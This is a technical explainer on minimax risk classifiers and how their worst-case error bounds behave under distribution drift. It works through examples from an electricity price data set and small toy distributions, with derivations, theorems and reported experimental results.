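# Worst-case error bounds for classifiers under distribution drift: the minimax risk approach

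## Classification error, drift and worst-case guarantees

Minimax risk classification is a machine-learning method for assigning each case to one of a few classes, such as an email to spam or not spam, or a card payment to fraud or honest. Most methods look for a rule that makes few mistakes on past data. This one looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case chance of a mistake across all the situations that the past data leave plausible, and it also reports that chance. The worst-case figure matters most when conditions change after training, because a good record on past data is then no longer a reliable guide.

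### Cases, labels and rules

A case is a list of measured features, and its label is the class it belongs to. The running example is a widely used data set on electricity prices in New South Wales, Australia. Each case is one half-hour. The features are the price and demand in New South Wales and in neighbouring Victoria, and the power transferred between the two states. The label is UP or DOWN, depending on whether the New South Wales price is above or below its average over the previous 24 hours. The data set covers 45,312 half-hours from May 1996 to December 1998, of which 58% are DOWN (Žliobaitė, 2013, *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*).

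A classification rule h predicts label y for case x with probability h(y|x). The rule is deterministic if these probabilities are all 0 or 1, and randomised otherwise. The 0-1 loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, so the expected loss on a case with true label y is 1 − h(y|x). For example, if a rule predicts UP with probability 0.7 for a half-hour whose true label is UP, its expected loss is 0.3.

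The error probability R(h) is the average of this loss over the distribution that currently produces the cases. The rule "always DOWN" has an error probability of 42% on the whole electricity record. The Bayes risk is the smallest error probability any rule can reach. The rule that reaches it picks the most probable label for each case (Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez, 2020, *Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees*). Nobody can apply that rule directly, because nobody knows the true probabilities.

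### Three ways the distribution can change

The joint distribution of features and labels splits into two parts. The class prior π is the probability of a class before the features are known, here the share of half-hours that are UP. The class-conditional distribution describes how the features vary within one class, for instance how often demand is high in the UP half-hours. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) notes that the two parts together determine the best possible classifier. Drift is any change over time in the joint distribution.

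A simplified market with one feature, high or low demand, and invented numbers shows how drift affects error. UP occurs in 40% of half-hours. Demand is high in 90% of the UP half-hours and in 40% of the DOWN ones. The rule "UP when demand is high, DOWN when it is low" misclassifies UP half-hours with low demand (0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04) and DOWN half-hours with high demand (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24), so its error probability is 28%. No other rule does better in this market. The table shows how the same rule performs under three separate changes.

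| | UP share | High demand among UP | High demand among DOWN | High demand overall | Error of the old rule | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 40% | 90% | 40% | 60% | 28% | 28% |
| Priors change | 20% | 90% | 40% | 50% | 34% | 20% |
| Features alone change | 55% | 98% | 80% | 90% | 37% | 37% |
| Class-conditional distributions change | 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 52% | 40% |

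When the priors change, each class looks the same as before, but UP half-hours become rarer. The old rule still misclassifies 10% of UP half-hours and 40% of DOWN ones, so its overall error increases because more half-hours are now DOWN. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) point out more generally that accuracy changes with the class priors even when the classifier and the look of each class stay the same. They recommend tracking the success rate within each class instead.

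A hot summer could change only the features. High demand would become common, but the chance of a rise would stay at 60% when demand is high and 10% when it is low. The old rule would still be the best available, but its error would increase because more half-hours would have high demand, when a rise is harder to predict.

In the last row neither the priors nor the overall level of demand moves, and yet demand has stopped carrying any information about the price. The old rule is now worse than a coin toss. Real power markets have seen a milder version of this. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) compares day-ahead electricity prices in 2020 with those of the 2022 energy crisis, when war in Ukraine, scarce gas and volatile fuel prices weakened the usual relationship between solar generation and price. (The study predicts the price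 itself, not a label.)

These changes are usually called prior shift or label shift when the class priors change, covariate shift when only the features change, and concept shift when the relationship between features and labels changes. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives a version of this list. Usage is not settled. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) uses "class drift" for a change in the probability of a label given the features, while *Understanding Concept Drift* (Webb, Lee and colleagues, 2017) uses it for a change in the class priors.

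The kinds of drift also overlap. In the "features alone" row of the table, the UP share and both class-conditional columns also change. The minimax method works with class priors multiplied by feature averages within each class, and a pure covariate shift generally changes both the priors and the averages.

Webb, Lee and colleagues compared the 30 days before each date with the 30 days after it in the actual electricity record. They measured total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Drift in the features jumped on 2 May 1997, when a trial of interstate electricity trading began, and drift in the class-conditional distributions followed it closely. Drift in the priors stayed low. Some of the jump may be an artefact of record-keeping. It came mostly from three features (Victorian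 price, Victorian demand and the transfer), which entered the data set only on that date, according to *Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift* (2020). Constants fill the older records for those features.

### Why an old test score guarantees nothing

The standard way to check a classifier is to run it on labelled cases set aside for testing and count the mistakes. Statistical methods can turn that count into a rigorous upper bound on the true error. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Available Guardrails* that if a classifier's true error on the cases it answers is 5%, then 179 labelled examples give an 80% chance of certifying, at 95% confidence, that the error is below 10%. But the bound holds only for the distribution that supplied the examples. The 28% in the table's first row was correct, but it puts no limit on the 52% in the last row.

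New cases without labels are usually plentiful, but they are not enough to determine the old rule's error after drift. Suppose fresh records show high demand in 50% of half-hours instead of 60%. If only the priors have changed, the UP share has fallen to 20% and the old rule's error is 34%. If only the features have changed, its error is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 25%. Both possibilities fit the same old labelled data and new unlabelled data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved more generally, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, that for an arbitrary classifier such data determine the new accuracy only when some assumption about the shift fixes the new probability of each label given the features.

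Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels and must include the true one with a chosen probability in every class. They construct two scenarios with the same old labelled data and the same new features, but one class occupies a different region of the feature space in each. A method without new labels behaves identically in both scenarios, even with unlimited unlabelled data, so if it is reliable in both, it must return needlessly large sets in one of them.

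Fresh labels would make it possible to measure a classifier's current error, but they often come late or only for some cases. Card fraud can take weeks to confirm, for example, and lenders learn the outcome only for the applicants they accepted (Prati and de Faria). A guarantee on current error therefore has to rest on an assumption about how far the distribution could have moved. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) states that it is "clearly impossible to guarantee upper bounds on test error for all shifts".

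### The minimax idea and its two uses

The minimax approach makes the assumption explicit. Write down an uncertainty set U, the collection of distributions that might be the current one. For each rule, find its largest error probability anywhere in U. Then choose the rule for which this largest error is smallest. In symbols, with ℓ(h, p) for the error probability of rule h under distribution p, the guaranteed value is

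R(U) = min over h of ( max over p in U of ℓ(h, p) ).

Let U consist of the four rows of the table. The old rule's worst error is 52%, and "Always DOWN" reaches 55% in the row where only the features change. A randomised rule that tosses a fair coin when demand is high and answers DOWN when demand is low has errors of 34%, 27%, 46% and 46% down the four rows. Its worst error is 46%, and no rule, randomised or not, has a lower one, so R(U) is 46%.

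The rule's error is at most 46% whichever row describes the market today, and the same holds for any mixture of the rows. This protection makes the rule less accurate than the old one if nothing has changed, with an error of 34% instead of 28%. The guarantee also doesn't apply outside U. If the UP share reached 60% and demand were uninformative, the error would be 54%.

In general, if the set of distributions U contains the true distribution, the worst error over U is at least as large as the true error. *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss* (Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald, 2022) contrasts this approach with ordinary training, which amounts to using a set U that contains only the training sample's distribution. A minimax risk classifier (MRC) uses the much larger set of all distributions whose feature averages lie within a stated margin of their estimates. The reported bound is R(U), which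 the papers call the "minimax risk".

"Minimax risk" has another standard meaning. In *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift*, Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) study how accurately any method can learn a distribution that keeps changing. Their minimax risk is the lowest worst-case error that any estimation method can achieve, where the worst case is taken over all sequences of distributions within a drift limit. The resulting minimax rate describes how hard a learning problem is before any data arrive. For classification, they cite a known result that if the distribution moves by at most Δ per step in total variation distance, the best method's error exceeds that of the best rule in a given family by an amount of order (νΔ)^(1/3). Here ν is the VC dimension, which measures how rich the family is, and for a fixed family, cutting the drift to an eighth halves the rate.

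The minimax rate applies to every possible method, but it omits constant factors and requires a value for Δ. The reported bound gives an error figure for a particular classifier on a particular day if U contains the truth, which the rate does not. A classifier can have a reported bound of 46% even when the minimax rate is excellent, because the rate concerns the error that learning adds, while the 46% includes error that no rule could avoid.

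### Error now, mistakes so far, and excess error

Guarantees for drifting data also differ in the quantity they bound. Some bound the current error probability, R(h_t), where h_t is the rule in use at time t. Others bound the total number of mistakes so far, or the excess error, which is how much worse the rule does than the best possible rule or the best rule in some family. A guarantee on one of these quantities does not necessarily limit the others.

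The total number of mistakes over a period can hide a high current error probability. Suppose the old demand rule runs for 1,000 half-hours before any change and then for one day, 48 half-hours, after demand has stopped predicting the class. The expected share of mistakes over the whole period is 29%, but the error probability is now 52%. A rule can also have a lower error but a larger excess, which is the avoidable part of the error. The old rule has an error of 37% and no excess when only the features change, whereas it has an error of 34% and an excess of 14 percentage points when the priors change.

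In some of the theory, excess error and error are equal. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015), for example, assumes that at each moment some rule in the family labels every case correctly, so the best error is zero. That assumption can't be relied on for electricity prices, where even a low error rate can mislead. Žliobaitė found that repeating the previous half-hour's label, without using the features, is right 85% of the time because rises and falls come in long runs. Most of the adaptive classifiers in the same test did worse.

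For MRCs on drifting data, Álvarez, Mazuelas and Lozano (2022), in *Minimax Classification under Concept Drift with Multidimensional Adaptation and Performance Guarantees*, proved bounds on both the error now and the total. If the margins in each uncertainty set U_t are wide enough to cover the errors in the estimated averages, then R(h_t) ≤ R(U_t) at every step. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes over T steps is also at most

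R(U_1) + … + R(U_T) + √(2T log(1/δ)).

The square-root term allows for chance variation in the number of mistakes. Over 45,312 half-hours with δ = 0.05, it comes to about 521 mistakes, or 1.2% of the cases, so over a long record the guarantee depends almost entirely on the reported bounds. Earlier theories of drift either bounded the current error using the distance between successive distributions or bounded total mistakes relative to a changing sequence of comparison rules. Álvarez and colleagues object that a user cannot compute the quantities in those bounds while the classifier is learning.

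### A short history

Minimax rules are much older than machine learning. Designers of signal detectors used them when they did not know how often a signal would be present. In machine learning the idea became robust risk minimisation, the search for rules with the smallest worst-case loss over a set of distributions, called the uncertainty set. Several groups applied it to the 0-1 loss around 2015 and 2016, but most admitted only distributions whose features matched the training sample exactly. With a finite sample, such a set leaves out the true distribution, so the worst case over it does not bound the true error. Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez removed that restriction in 2020 and introduced minimax risk classifiers (MRCs). In a fuller treatment, with a journal version in 2023, Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald extended the theory to infinite sets of possible cases and to uncertainty sets that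 do not contain the true distribution. In 2022 Álvarez and colleagues adapted MRCs to drift by updating the uncertainty set after each labelled case, and a 2023 conference paper extended the approach to continual learning, where a system must handle a growing sequence of tasks. Álvarez, Mazuelas and Lozano (2025), in *Supervised Learning with Evolving Tasks and Performance Guarantees*, combined the work on drift and continual learning and worked out how much data from neighbouring tasks add to the effective sample size, the number of samples from the current distribution alone that would give the same guarantee.

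## The worst-case error of a classifier when the distribution stays fixed

Minimax risk classifiers are easiest to understand when the distribution stays fixed. The training data are then n independent cases from the same distribution as future cases. The sample gives imperfect but up-to-date information about that distribution, and the only question is how much uncertainty remains.

### The feature mapping and the uncertainty set

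The feature mapping Φ turns a case x and a label y into a vector of numbers. Mazuelas and colleagues divide this vector into one block per class, put the features of the case in the block for y, and fill the other blocks with zeros. With two classes and a single feature x, Φ(x, 1) = (x, 0) and Φ(x, 2) = (0, x).

The mean vector τ is the average of Φ over the true distribution. A block is zero unless the case belongs to its class, so each component of τ is a class prior multiplied by a feature average within that class. Nobody knows τ, but the average of Φ over the training cases gives an estimate, τ̂. The confidence vector λ sets how large an error to allow for in each component of τ̂. The uncertainty set U then contains every distribution p whose own average of Φ lies within those margins:

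U = { p : |E_p[Φ] − τ̂| ≤ λ in every component }.

There is no other restriction. The features need not follow a normal distribution, and the labels need not depend on them in any particular way.

The rest of this section uses a small example with one feature, x, which is either −1 or +1, and two equally common classes. The average of x is +0.6 in class 1 and −0.6 in class 2, so x is +1 in 80% of class 1 and −1 in 80% of class 2. The mean vector is τ = (0.5 × 0.6, 0.5 × −0.6) = (0.3, −0.3).

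Even with no allowance for error (λ = 0), U contains more than the true distribution. For example, class 1 could make up 30% of cases and always have x = +1, while class 2 makes up 70% and has an average x of −3/7. The products are still 0.3 and −0.3. The share of class 1 can be anything from 30% to 70%.

### The optimisation problem and the rule

The min-max problem ranges over every possible rule and every distribution in U, which looks hopeless to compute. Duality makes it manageable. For a fixed rule, the search for the worst distribution in U is a linear program, because both the error and the constraints are linear in the probabilities. The dual of that program has one variable for each component of Φ. Collect these variables in a weight vector μ, carry out the minimisation over rules as well, and the whole problem becomes

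minimise over μ: 1 − τ̂ᵀμ + φ(μ) + λᵀ|μ|,

where

φ(μ) = max over cases x and non-empty sets of labels C of ( Σ_{y in C} Φ(x, y)ᵀμ − 1 ) / |C|.

The problem is convex, so it has no false minima. The number Φ(x, y)ᵀμ is a score for label y in case x. The function φ(μ) is the smallest number that, subtracted from all the scores, leaves positive remainders that add up to at most 1 in every case. Those remainders can therefore serve as probabilities. With μ* for the best weights and (·)₊ for "replace by zero if negative", the classifier is

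h(y|x) = ( Φ(x, y)ᵀμ* − φ(μ*) )₊ / c_x,

where c_x is the sum of the remainders for that case. If they are all zero, the rule gives every label the same probability.

In the example, the best weights are μ = (½, −½). The table lists the fractions that φ compares.

| | C = {1} | C = {2} | C = {1, 2} |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = +1 | −½ | −1½ | −½ |
| x = −1 | −1½ | −½ | −½ |

The largest entry is −½, so φ(μ) = −½. With λ = 0 the objective is 1 − (0.15 + 0.15) − 0.5 = 0.2. Because the example is symmetric, we only need to check weights of the form μ = (t, −t) to show that no other choice gives a lower objective. For these weights the objective is 0.5 − 0.6t up to t = ½ and 0.4t after that, so its minimum is 0.2 at t = ½.

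For x = +1, the rule assigns probability ½ + ½ = 1 to class 1 and −½ + ½ = 0 to class 2. For x = −1, these probabilities are reversed. The classifier therefore predicts class 1 exactly when x = +1, and its error probability is 20%, the same as the bound.

If λ allows an error of ℓ in each component, the objective grows by ℓ × (½ + ½), so the bound is 0.2 + ℓ until it reaches 0.5 at ℓ = 0.3. For larger ℓ, the best weights are zero and the rule picks each label with probability ½.

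### Why the optimum is an upper bound on the error

The proof that R(U) bounds the error needs only a few lines. By construction, the rule satisfies

h(y|x) ≥ Φ(x, y)ᵀμ − φ(μ) for every case and label.

Take the average of both sides over the true distribution. The left side becomes the probability of a correct answer, 1 − R(h), and the right side becomes τᵀμ − φ(μ). Rearranging gives

R(h) ≤ 1 − τᵀμ + φ(μ).

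This still contains the unknown τ. If the true distribution is in U, each component of τ differs from that of τ̂ by at most the corresponding component of λ, so replacing τ with τ̂ costs at most λᵀ|μ|:

R(h) ≤ 1 − τ̂ᵀμ + φ(μ) + λᵀ|μ|.

The right side is the function that training minimises, and its minimum is the reported bound.

By this argument, any weights μ, optimal or not, give a valid bound for their own rule, and training looks for the weights with the lowest bound. Duality is needed to show that no rule of any kind has a worst-case error over U smaller than that lowest bound. Mazuelas and colleagues proved this under mild conditions. When the set of possible cases is finite, for example, U only has to be nonempty.

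The bound applies to the randomised rule. In practice people often prefer the deterministic version, which always picks the label with the highest score. It errs only when the randomised rule gives the true label probability ½ or less, in which case the randomised rule's expected loss is at least ½. So the deterministic rule has at most twice the error probability of the randomised rule, and often less. R(U) alone therefore guarantees that its error probability is at most 2R(U), although solving a second convex problem can give a tighter bound.

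### How the guarantee improves with more data

The proof assumes that the margins in λ are wide enough. In 2020 Mazuelas and colleagues used a standard inequality for averages of bounded quantities to choose them. If Φ has m components and component i can vary over a range of d_i, the margin

λ_i = d_i √( log(2m/δ) / 2n )

ensures that U contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. This requires choosing the features before seeing the data.

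The example uses two components with a range of 2 and δ = 0.05, which gives the following figures. The bound in the third column assumes that τ̂ equals τ.

| Training cases | Margin ℓ | Reported bound | Highest value the theorem below allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.296 | 49.6% | 79.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.094 | 29.4% | 38.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 23.0% | 25.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.009 | 20.9% | 21.9% |

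The true error is 20% in every row. Here, a hundred cases are more than enough to find the right rule, but they give almost no guarantee about its error.

The last column comes from the finite-sample theorem. Let R∞ be the value that R(U) would take if the mean vector were known exactly, and let μ∞ be the weights that reach it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R(U) ≤ R∞ + 2λᵀ|μ∞|.

The margins shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so the possible excess over R∞ does too, and halving it takes four times as much data. This rate does not get worse as the number of measurements per case, d, grows, whereas guarantees for uncertainty sets based on Wasserstein distance shrink only as 1/n^(1/d). But the theorem compares the classifier only with R∞. If the features are poor, R∞ can be far above the Bayes risk, the smallest possible error, and more data will not close that gap.

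Most experiments with MRCs use much smaller margins than the formula requires. Mazuelas and colleagues set each margin to 0.3 times the standard error of its average. A roughly normal estimate falls that close to the truth only about 24% of the time, so U usually doesn't contain the true distribution, and R(U) estimates the error without guaranteeing a bound on it. R(U) did well as an estimate. Over ten data sets and many settings, it differed from the randomised rule's measured error by around 5 percentage points. The deterministic rule has its own bound, which differed from that rule's measured error by around 10 points.

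### Lower bounds and the meaning of "tight"

Searching for the best distribution in U instead of the worst gives a lower bound on the error. In the example, the lower bound is 0.2 − ℓ for small ℓ. With a margin of 0.05, the error must be between 15% and 25%.

The papers describe these bounds as tight, meaning that some distribution in U attains them. If the estimated mean vector is (0.3, −0.3), the margin is 0.05, and the true mean vector is (0.25, −0.25), the error is exactly 25%, so no smaller number could be a valid bound for all of U. The error may be lower for any other distribution in U, and tightness does not limit how much lower.

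The gap between the bounds varies a great deal in practice. In 2020 Mazuelas and colleagues computed both bounds for six small data sets, and the measured error fell between them every time. The narrowest interval was 28% to 30%, for records of liver patients in India, with a measured error of 29%. The widest was 22% to 47%, for types of glass, with a measured error of 36%. The margins were again small, about an eighth of what the formula requires for 95% confidence.

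In *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez (2025) reported much larger gaps on bigger data sets. The image features in their tests came from a neural network that turns each picture into 512 numbers.

| Data set | Classes | Reported bound | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsar signals | 2 | 6% | 4% |
| House16 (tabular data) | 2 | 27% | 26% |
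| Photographs of cats and dogs | 2 | 21% | 1% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 41% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 57% | 17% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100 | 66% | 55% |

For cats and dogs, the bound on the error rate is 21%, but the classifier's measured error rate is 1%. Part of the difference arises because the bounds apply to the randomised rule, while the errors were measured on the deterministic version. For the deterministic version, the 21% bound guarantees only that the error rate is at most 42%.

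### Whether a few averages say enough

These gaps support the objection that a set of distributions defined by a few averages may be far too large. Very different distributions can have the same averages, so the worst case in the set may be unlike any distribution that occurs in practice.

A variation on the example shows how this happens. Let x take the values −3, −1, 1 and 3, and suppose that class 1 always has x = 1 and class 2 always has x = −1. The classes are equally common, so τ = (½, −½), and the sign of x identifies the class. The same averages also fit a distribution in which x is always −3 or 3 and has the wrong sign in a third of cases. With μ = (1/6, −1/6), the MRC has a reported bound of 33%. Its randomised rule gives class 1 a probability of only 2/3 when x = 1, so its actual error is also a third. The deterministic version makes no errors on the original distribution, but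 its worst-case error over U is 50%.

In *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025) write the two-class problem in a form that explains the loss. The objective is ½ minus the average margin, plus a penalty on the weights. The margin is the score in favour of the correct class, and it must lie between −½ and ½ for every possible case. The bound can be near zero only if nearly all cases have a margin close to ½. The rare value x = 3 prevents this, because weights that keep its margin at ½ leave the ordinary cases at 1/6. A deterministic classifier only needs the score to have the correct sign, which is much easier to achieve.

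Adding features fixes this. If the mapping also includes the sign of x, the new averages rule out any case with the wrong sign, and the bound drops from 33% to zero (apart from sampling error). Mazuelas and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for random features taken from a characteristic kernel, a measure of similarity whose averages differ for any two different distributions. As the number of features grows without limit, R∞ approaches the Bayes risk whatever the true distribution is. The classifier's error also approaches the Bayes risk if the number of features grows no faster than some power of n and the margins shrink somewhat more slowly than 1/√n.

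Boosting is a practical way to use very many features. It combines many simple rules, such as small decision trees, whose predictions serve as the features here. Mazuelas and Álvarez argue that such a rich collection keeps U small. On eight common data sets, their reported bound was within 4 percentage points of the measured error. On three, it was slightly below that error, so with their default margins, too, the bound is more an estimate than a guarantee.

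Adding a feature can lower R∞, but it adds another average to estimate. In the simplified electricity market before any change, if Φ records only the label, U∞ (the uncertainty set with exact averages) contains every distribution with 40% UP. The best rule is then "always DOWN", with R∞ = 40%. If Φ also records whether demand is high, the averages determine the distribution, and R∞ falls to the Bayes risk of 28%.

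Now allow an error of ℓ in each component. The first bound becomes 40% + ℓ. The second becomes 28% + 3ℓ, because the error of the demand rule combines three estimated quantities: the share of UP, the share of half-hours that are UP with high demand, and the share that are DOWN with high demand. The demand feature therefore pays for itself only if ℓ is below 6 percentage points. With δ = 0.05, the margin formula puts that at about 700 half-hours. Between about 250 and 700, the best weights on demand are zero, and below 250 the bound is stuck at 50%. (These figures treat the half-hours as independent. Real price movements come in runs, so a real market would need more.)

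The term λᵀ|μ| makes this choice automatically. It has the same form as the L1 penalty that statisticians use to remove weak features, but each feature's penalty depends on the uncertainty of its average. The number of features affects the margins only through a logarithm, so going from 100 features to 10,000 widens each margin by about a quarter. The sum in λᵀ|μ| usually has a larger effect, because it can grow with every feature that receives a nonzero weight.

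Even a loose bound can help choose between classifiers. Mazuelas and colleagues used R(U) to select the scale of their random features. This takes one optimisation per candidate scale, whereas ordinary cross-validation needs ten. On all ten data sets, the resulting deterministic MRC's error was within one percentage point of that of a support vector machine (a standard classifier) tuned by cross-validation.

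### Computing the classifier

The hard part of the optimisation is computing φ(μ), a maximum over every possible case and every set of labels. The two-point example has only six combinations of case and label set. Photographs have far too many possible cases to list, so in practice the maximum is taken over the training cases alone.

That shortcut can make the bound too low, because a case outside the sample might produce a larger φ. Mazuelas and colleagues proved that the discrepancy shrinks roughly as 1/√s, where s is the number of cases used, but the constants in the theorem are very large. With two classes, two components and 10,000 cases, the correction exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. The real discrepancy seems to be much smaller. In tests on census records and pulsar signals, the results from a modest sample quickly approached those from the full data set.

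The number of label sets causes a different difficulty. With k classes there are 2^k − 1 nonempty label sets, which comes to 1,023 for ten classes and about 10^30 for a hundred. The optimization problem, written as a linear program, has one constraint for each combination of case and label set.

Bondugula and colleagues use an algorithm that starts with only a few constraints and features and solves that small program. It then finds the constraints that the solution violates most and the omitted features that could improve it most, adds them, and solves again. It stops when no violation exceeds a chosen tolerance. The approach works because only a small share of the constraints and features affect the optimal solution.

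Sorting the labels by score makes it possible to find the most violated constraint for a case without checking every set of labels. For any size, the best set consists of the labels with the highest scores. Suppose the scores are 0.9, 0.5 and −0.2. The top label alone gives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, the top two give (1.4 − 1)/2 = 0.2, and all three give (1.2 − 1)/3 = 0.07. The value falls at the third label, so the search stops with the top two. The work per case grows only slightly faster than the number of classes, instead of doubling with each new class.

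The new algorithm took about 42 minutes on MNIST, compared with 50 hours for the earlier subgradient method, which improves the weights in many small steps. On CIFAR-100 it took 27 hours, while the older methods produced no solution within the time and memory limits. It was typically about ten times faster on two-class problems with many cases, but only two or three times faster when there were also tens of thousands of features. On one such collection of news articles, a comparable support vector machine trained about 30 times faster than the MRC.

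If stopping early leaves out some constraints, the reported bound can be too low by as much as the largest remaining violation, which was limited to 0.01. Where the exact optimum could be computed, the average difference was 0.002 or less. This is much smaller than the gaps in the table above, so faster computation makes MRCs usable on large data sets but does not tighten their bounds.

None of this is well suited to training deep neural networks, which learn from small batches of cases at a time. That works when the objective is an average over cases, but φ(μ) is a maximum. Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, changed both the loss and the uncertainty set to get round this. Their loss for a case with true label y is

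β (1 − h(y|x)^(1/β)).

At β = 1 this is the expected 0-1 loss. As β grows it approaches cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, which is easier to optimise but more sensitive to wrong labels. Unlike earlier methods that used the same family of losses, the minimax version makes the training problem convex in the scores, although training a whole deep network is still non-convex.

The uncertainty set now includes only distributions in which the cases, without their labels, follow the true distribution. This turns the maximum over cases into an average and makes U much smaller. In the example with values from −3 to 3, knowing that x is always −1 or 1 would reduce the bound from 33% to zero.

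If the true distribution is in this smaller set, the optimum is still an upper bound on the error of the randomised rule. But the true distribution of the cases is unknown, so training has to use the sample in its place. The set then leaves out the true distribution, as the uncertainty sets of most minimax methods for the 0-1 loss did before MRCs. The loss also overstates the error by up to β − 1, which is 0.4 at the default β = 1.4. The deep networks learned their features from the same data, and the margins are only 0.00001 standard deviations, so the usual argument that U contains the true distribution does not apply to them.

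The main experiments therefore measure accuracy rather than bounds. On CIFAR-100 with 40% of the training labels corrupted, the new method classified 52.7% of test images correctly, compared with 51.4% for the earlier non-convex version, 42.3% for ordinary cross-entropy and 42.0% for the minimax method with the 0-1 loss. With clean labels, the new method, the non-convex version and cross-entropy were within half a percentage point of one another. With the corrupted labels, the calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was 23.5% for the new method, 37.2% for the non-convex version and 6.1% for cross-entropy.

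## How drift in the class-conditional distributions changes the bound

The guarantee for a fixed distribution holds as long as the true mean vector τ lies within λ of its estimate τ̂. When the distribution drifts, τ̂ still describes past cases, so the current τ can move outside this margin no matter how much old data went into the estimate. In 2022, Álvarez and colleagues proved a limit on how far the error can then exceed the reported bound.

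### From changed features to an estimation gap

If only the class-conditional distributions change and τ̂ was correct beforehand, the gap in each component of τ is the class prior times the change in that class's feature average. (Wrong priors open gaps too, and the theorem covers them in the same way.)

Suppose the class averages in the two-point example shrink from +0.6 and −0.6 to +0.4 and −0.4. Each class makes up half of the cases, so τ moves from (0.3, −0.3) to (0.2, −0.2). If τ̂ stays at (0.3, −0.3), the estimation gap is 0.1 in each component.

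The same shift in a class that makes up 1% of cases would produce a gap of only 0.002, because the bound applies to the error over all cases and a rare class contributes little to it. A fraud detector could start missing most fraud with hardly any change in its overall error or in the bound.

If a class's features become more spread out but every average in Φ stays the same, τ does not change. The reported bound remains valid because U contains every distribution with those averages.

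### The theorem and the correction α

The theorem gives two upper bounds on the current error probability:

R(h) ≤ R(U) + α and R(h) ≤ R∞ + β.

Here R∞ is the value the reported bound would take if the current τ were known exactly. With μ for the weights of the rule in use and μ∞ for the weights that exact knowledge of τ would give, the general formulas are

α = (largest absolute component of |τ − τ̂| − λ) × (sum of the absolute components of μ),

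β = (largest component of |τ − τ̂| + largest component of λ) × (sum of the absolute components of μ∞ − μ).

If λ is at least as large as the gap in every component, the theorem also holds with α = 0 and β equal to twice the largest component of λ times the sum of the absolute values of the components of μ∞.

The proof for α starts from an inequality in the fixed-distribution proof:

R(h) ≤ 1 − τᵀμ + φ(μ).

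It doesn't involve τ̂ or λ, so with the current τ it holds after any drift. The reported bound contains the estimate instead:

R(U) = 1 − τ̂ᵀμ + φ(μ) + λᵀ|μ|.

Solving this for φ(μ) and substituting the result into the first inequality gives

R(h) ≤ R(U) + (τ̂ − τ)ᵀμ − λᵀ|μ|.

Call this the signed inequality, because it keeps track of the direction of each estimation error. The term (τ̂ − τ)ᵀμ adds up one product per component, an estimation error times a weight. No product can be larger than the absolute error times the absolute weight, so

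R(h) ≤ R(U) + (|τ − τ̂| − λ)ᵀ|μ|.

Each component of |τ − τ̂| − λ is the amount by which a gap between τ and τ̂ exceeds its margin. Replacing every component with the largest in absolute value gives the general formula for α. If no gap exceeds its margin, no component is positive, and the error is at most R(U).

Mazuelas and colleagues proved a forerunner of this theorem in 2020, bounding the error of a rule trained without margins. Their correction multiplies the sampling error of τ̂ by a limit on the size of the weights. If the distribution is fixed, the correction shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of training cases, but a gap caused by drift need not shrink as n grows.

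### When the classes move closer together

With λ = 0.05 in both components of the two-point example, the weights are (½, −½), the rule predicts class 1 exactly when x = +1, and the reported bound is 25%. After the class averages shrink to ±0.4, x has the expected sign in only 70% of cases, so the error probability is 30%, above the bound.

The gap of 0.1 exceeds the margin by 0.05 in each component, and the absolute weights sum to 1, so α = 0.05. R(U) + α is 30%, which equals the true error.

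The rule is still optimal, because the two classes now overlap more, which raises the Bayes risk to 30% as well. Knowing the new τ exactly would lead to the same weights. Only the reported figure of 25% is wrong, and retraining on fresh data would correct it without changing any predictions.

A gap matters more when the weights are larger, because the rule then depends more heavily on its averages. If λ were above 0.3, the weights would be zero and the rule would classify by coin toss. Its bound of 50% would hold under any drift, because a coin toss is wrong half the time whatever the classes look like.

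### One component at a time

The 2022 formula for α is simple but can be wasteful, because it combines the worst component with the weights of all the others. The inequality just before that step is sharper:

R(h) ≤ R(U) + (|τ − τ̂| − λ)ᵀ|μ|.

Mazuelas and colleagues proved this form for a fixed distribution, and Álvarez and colleagues applied it to changing distributions in 2025. Each uncovered gap now counts only in proportion to its own weight, and spare margin in one component can make up for a shortfall in another.

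Suppose only class 1 drifts in the two-point example, and its average falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The gap is 0.2 in the first component and zero in the second. Subtracting λ = 0.05 leaves uncovered parts of 0.15 and −0.05. The 2022 formula gives α = 0.15 × 1 = 0.15 and a bound of 40%. Calculated component by component, the correction is 0.15 × ½ − 0.05 × ½ = 0.05, and the bound is 30%. The true error is also 30%, because the rule now misclassifies 40% of class 1 and 20% of class 2.

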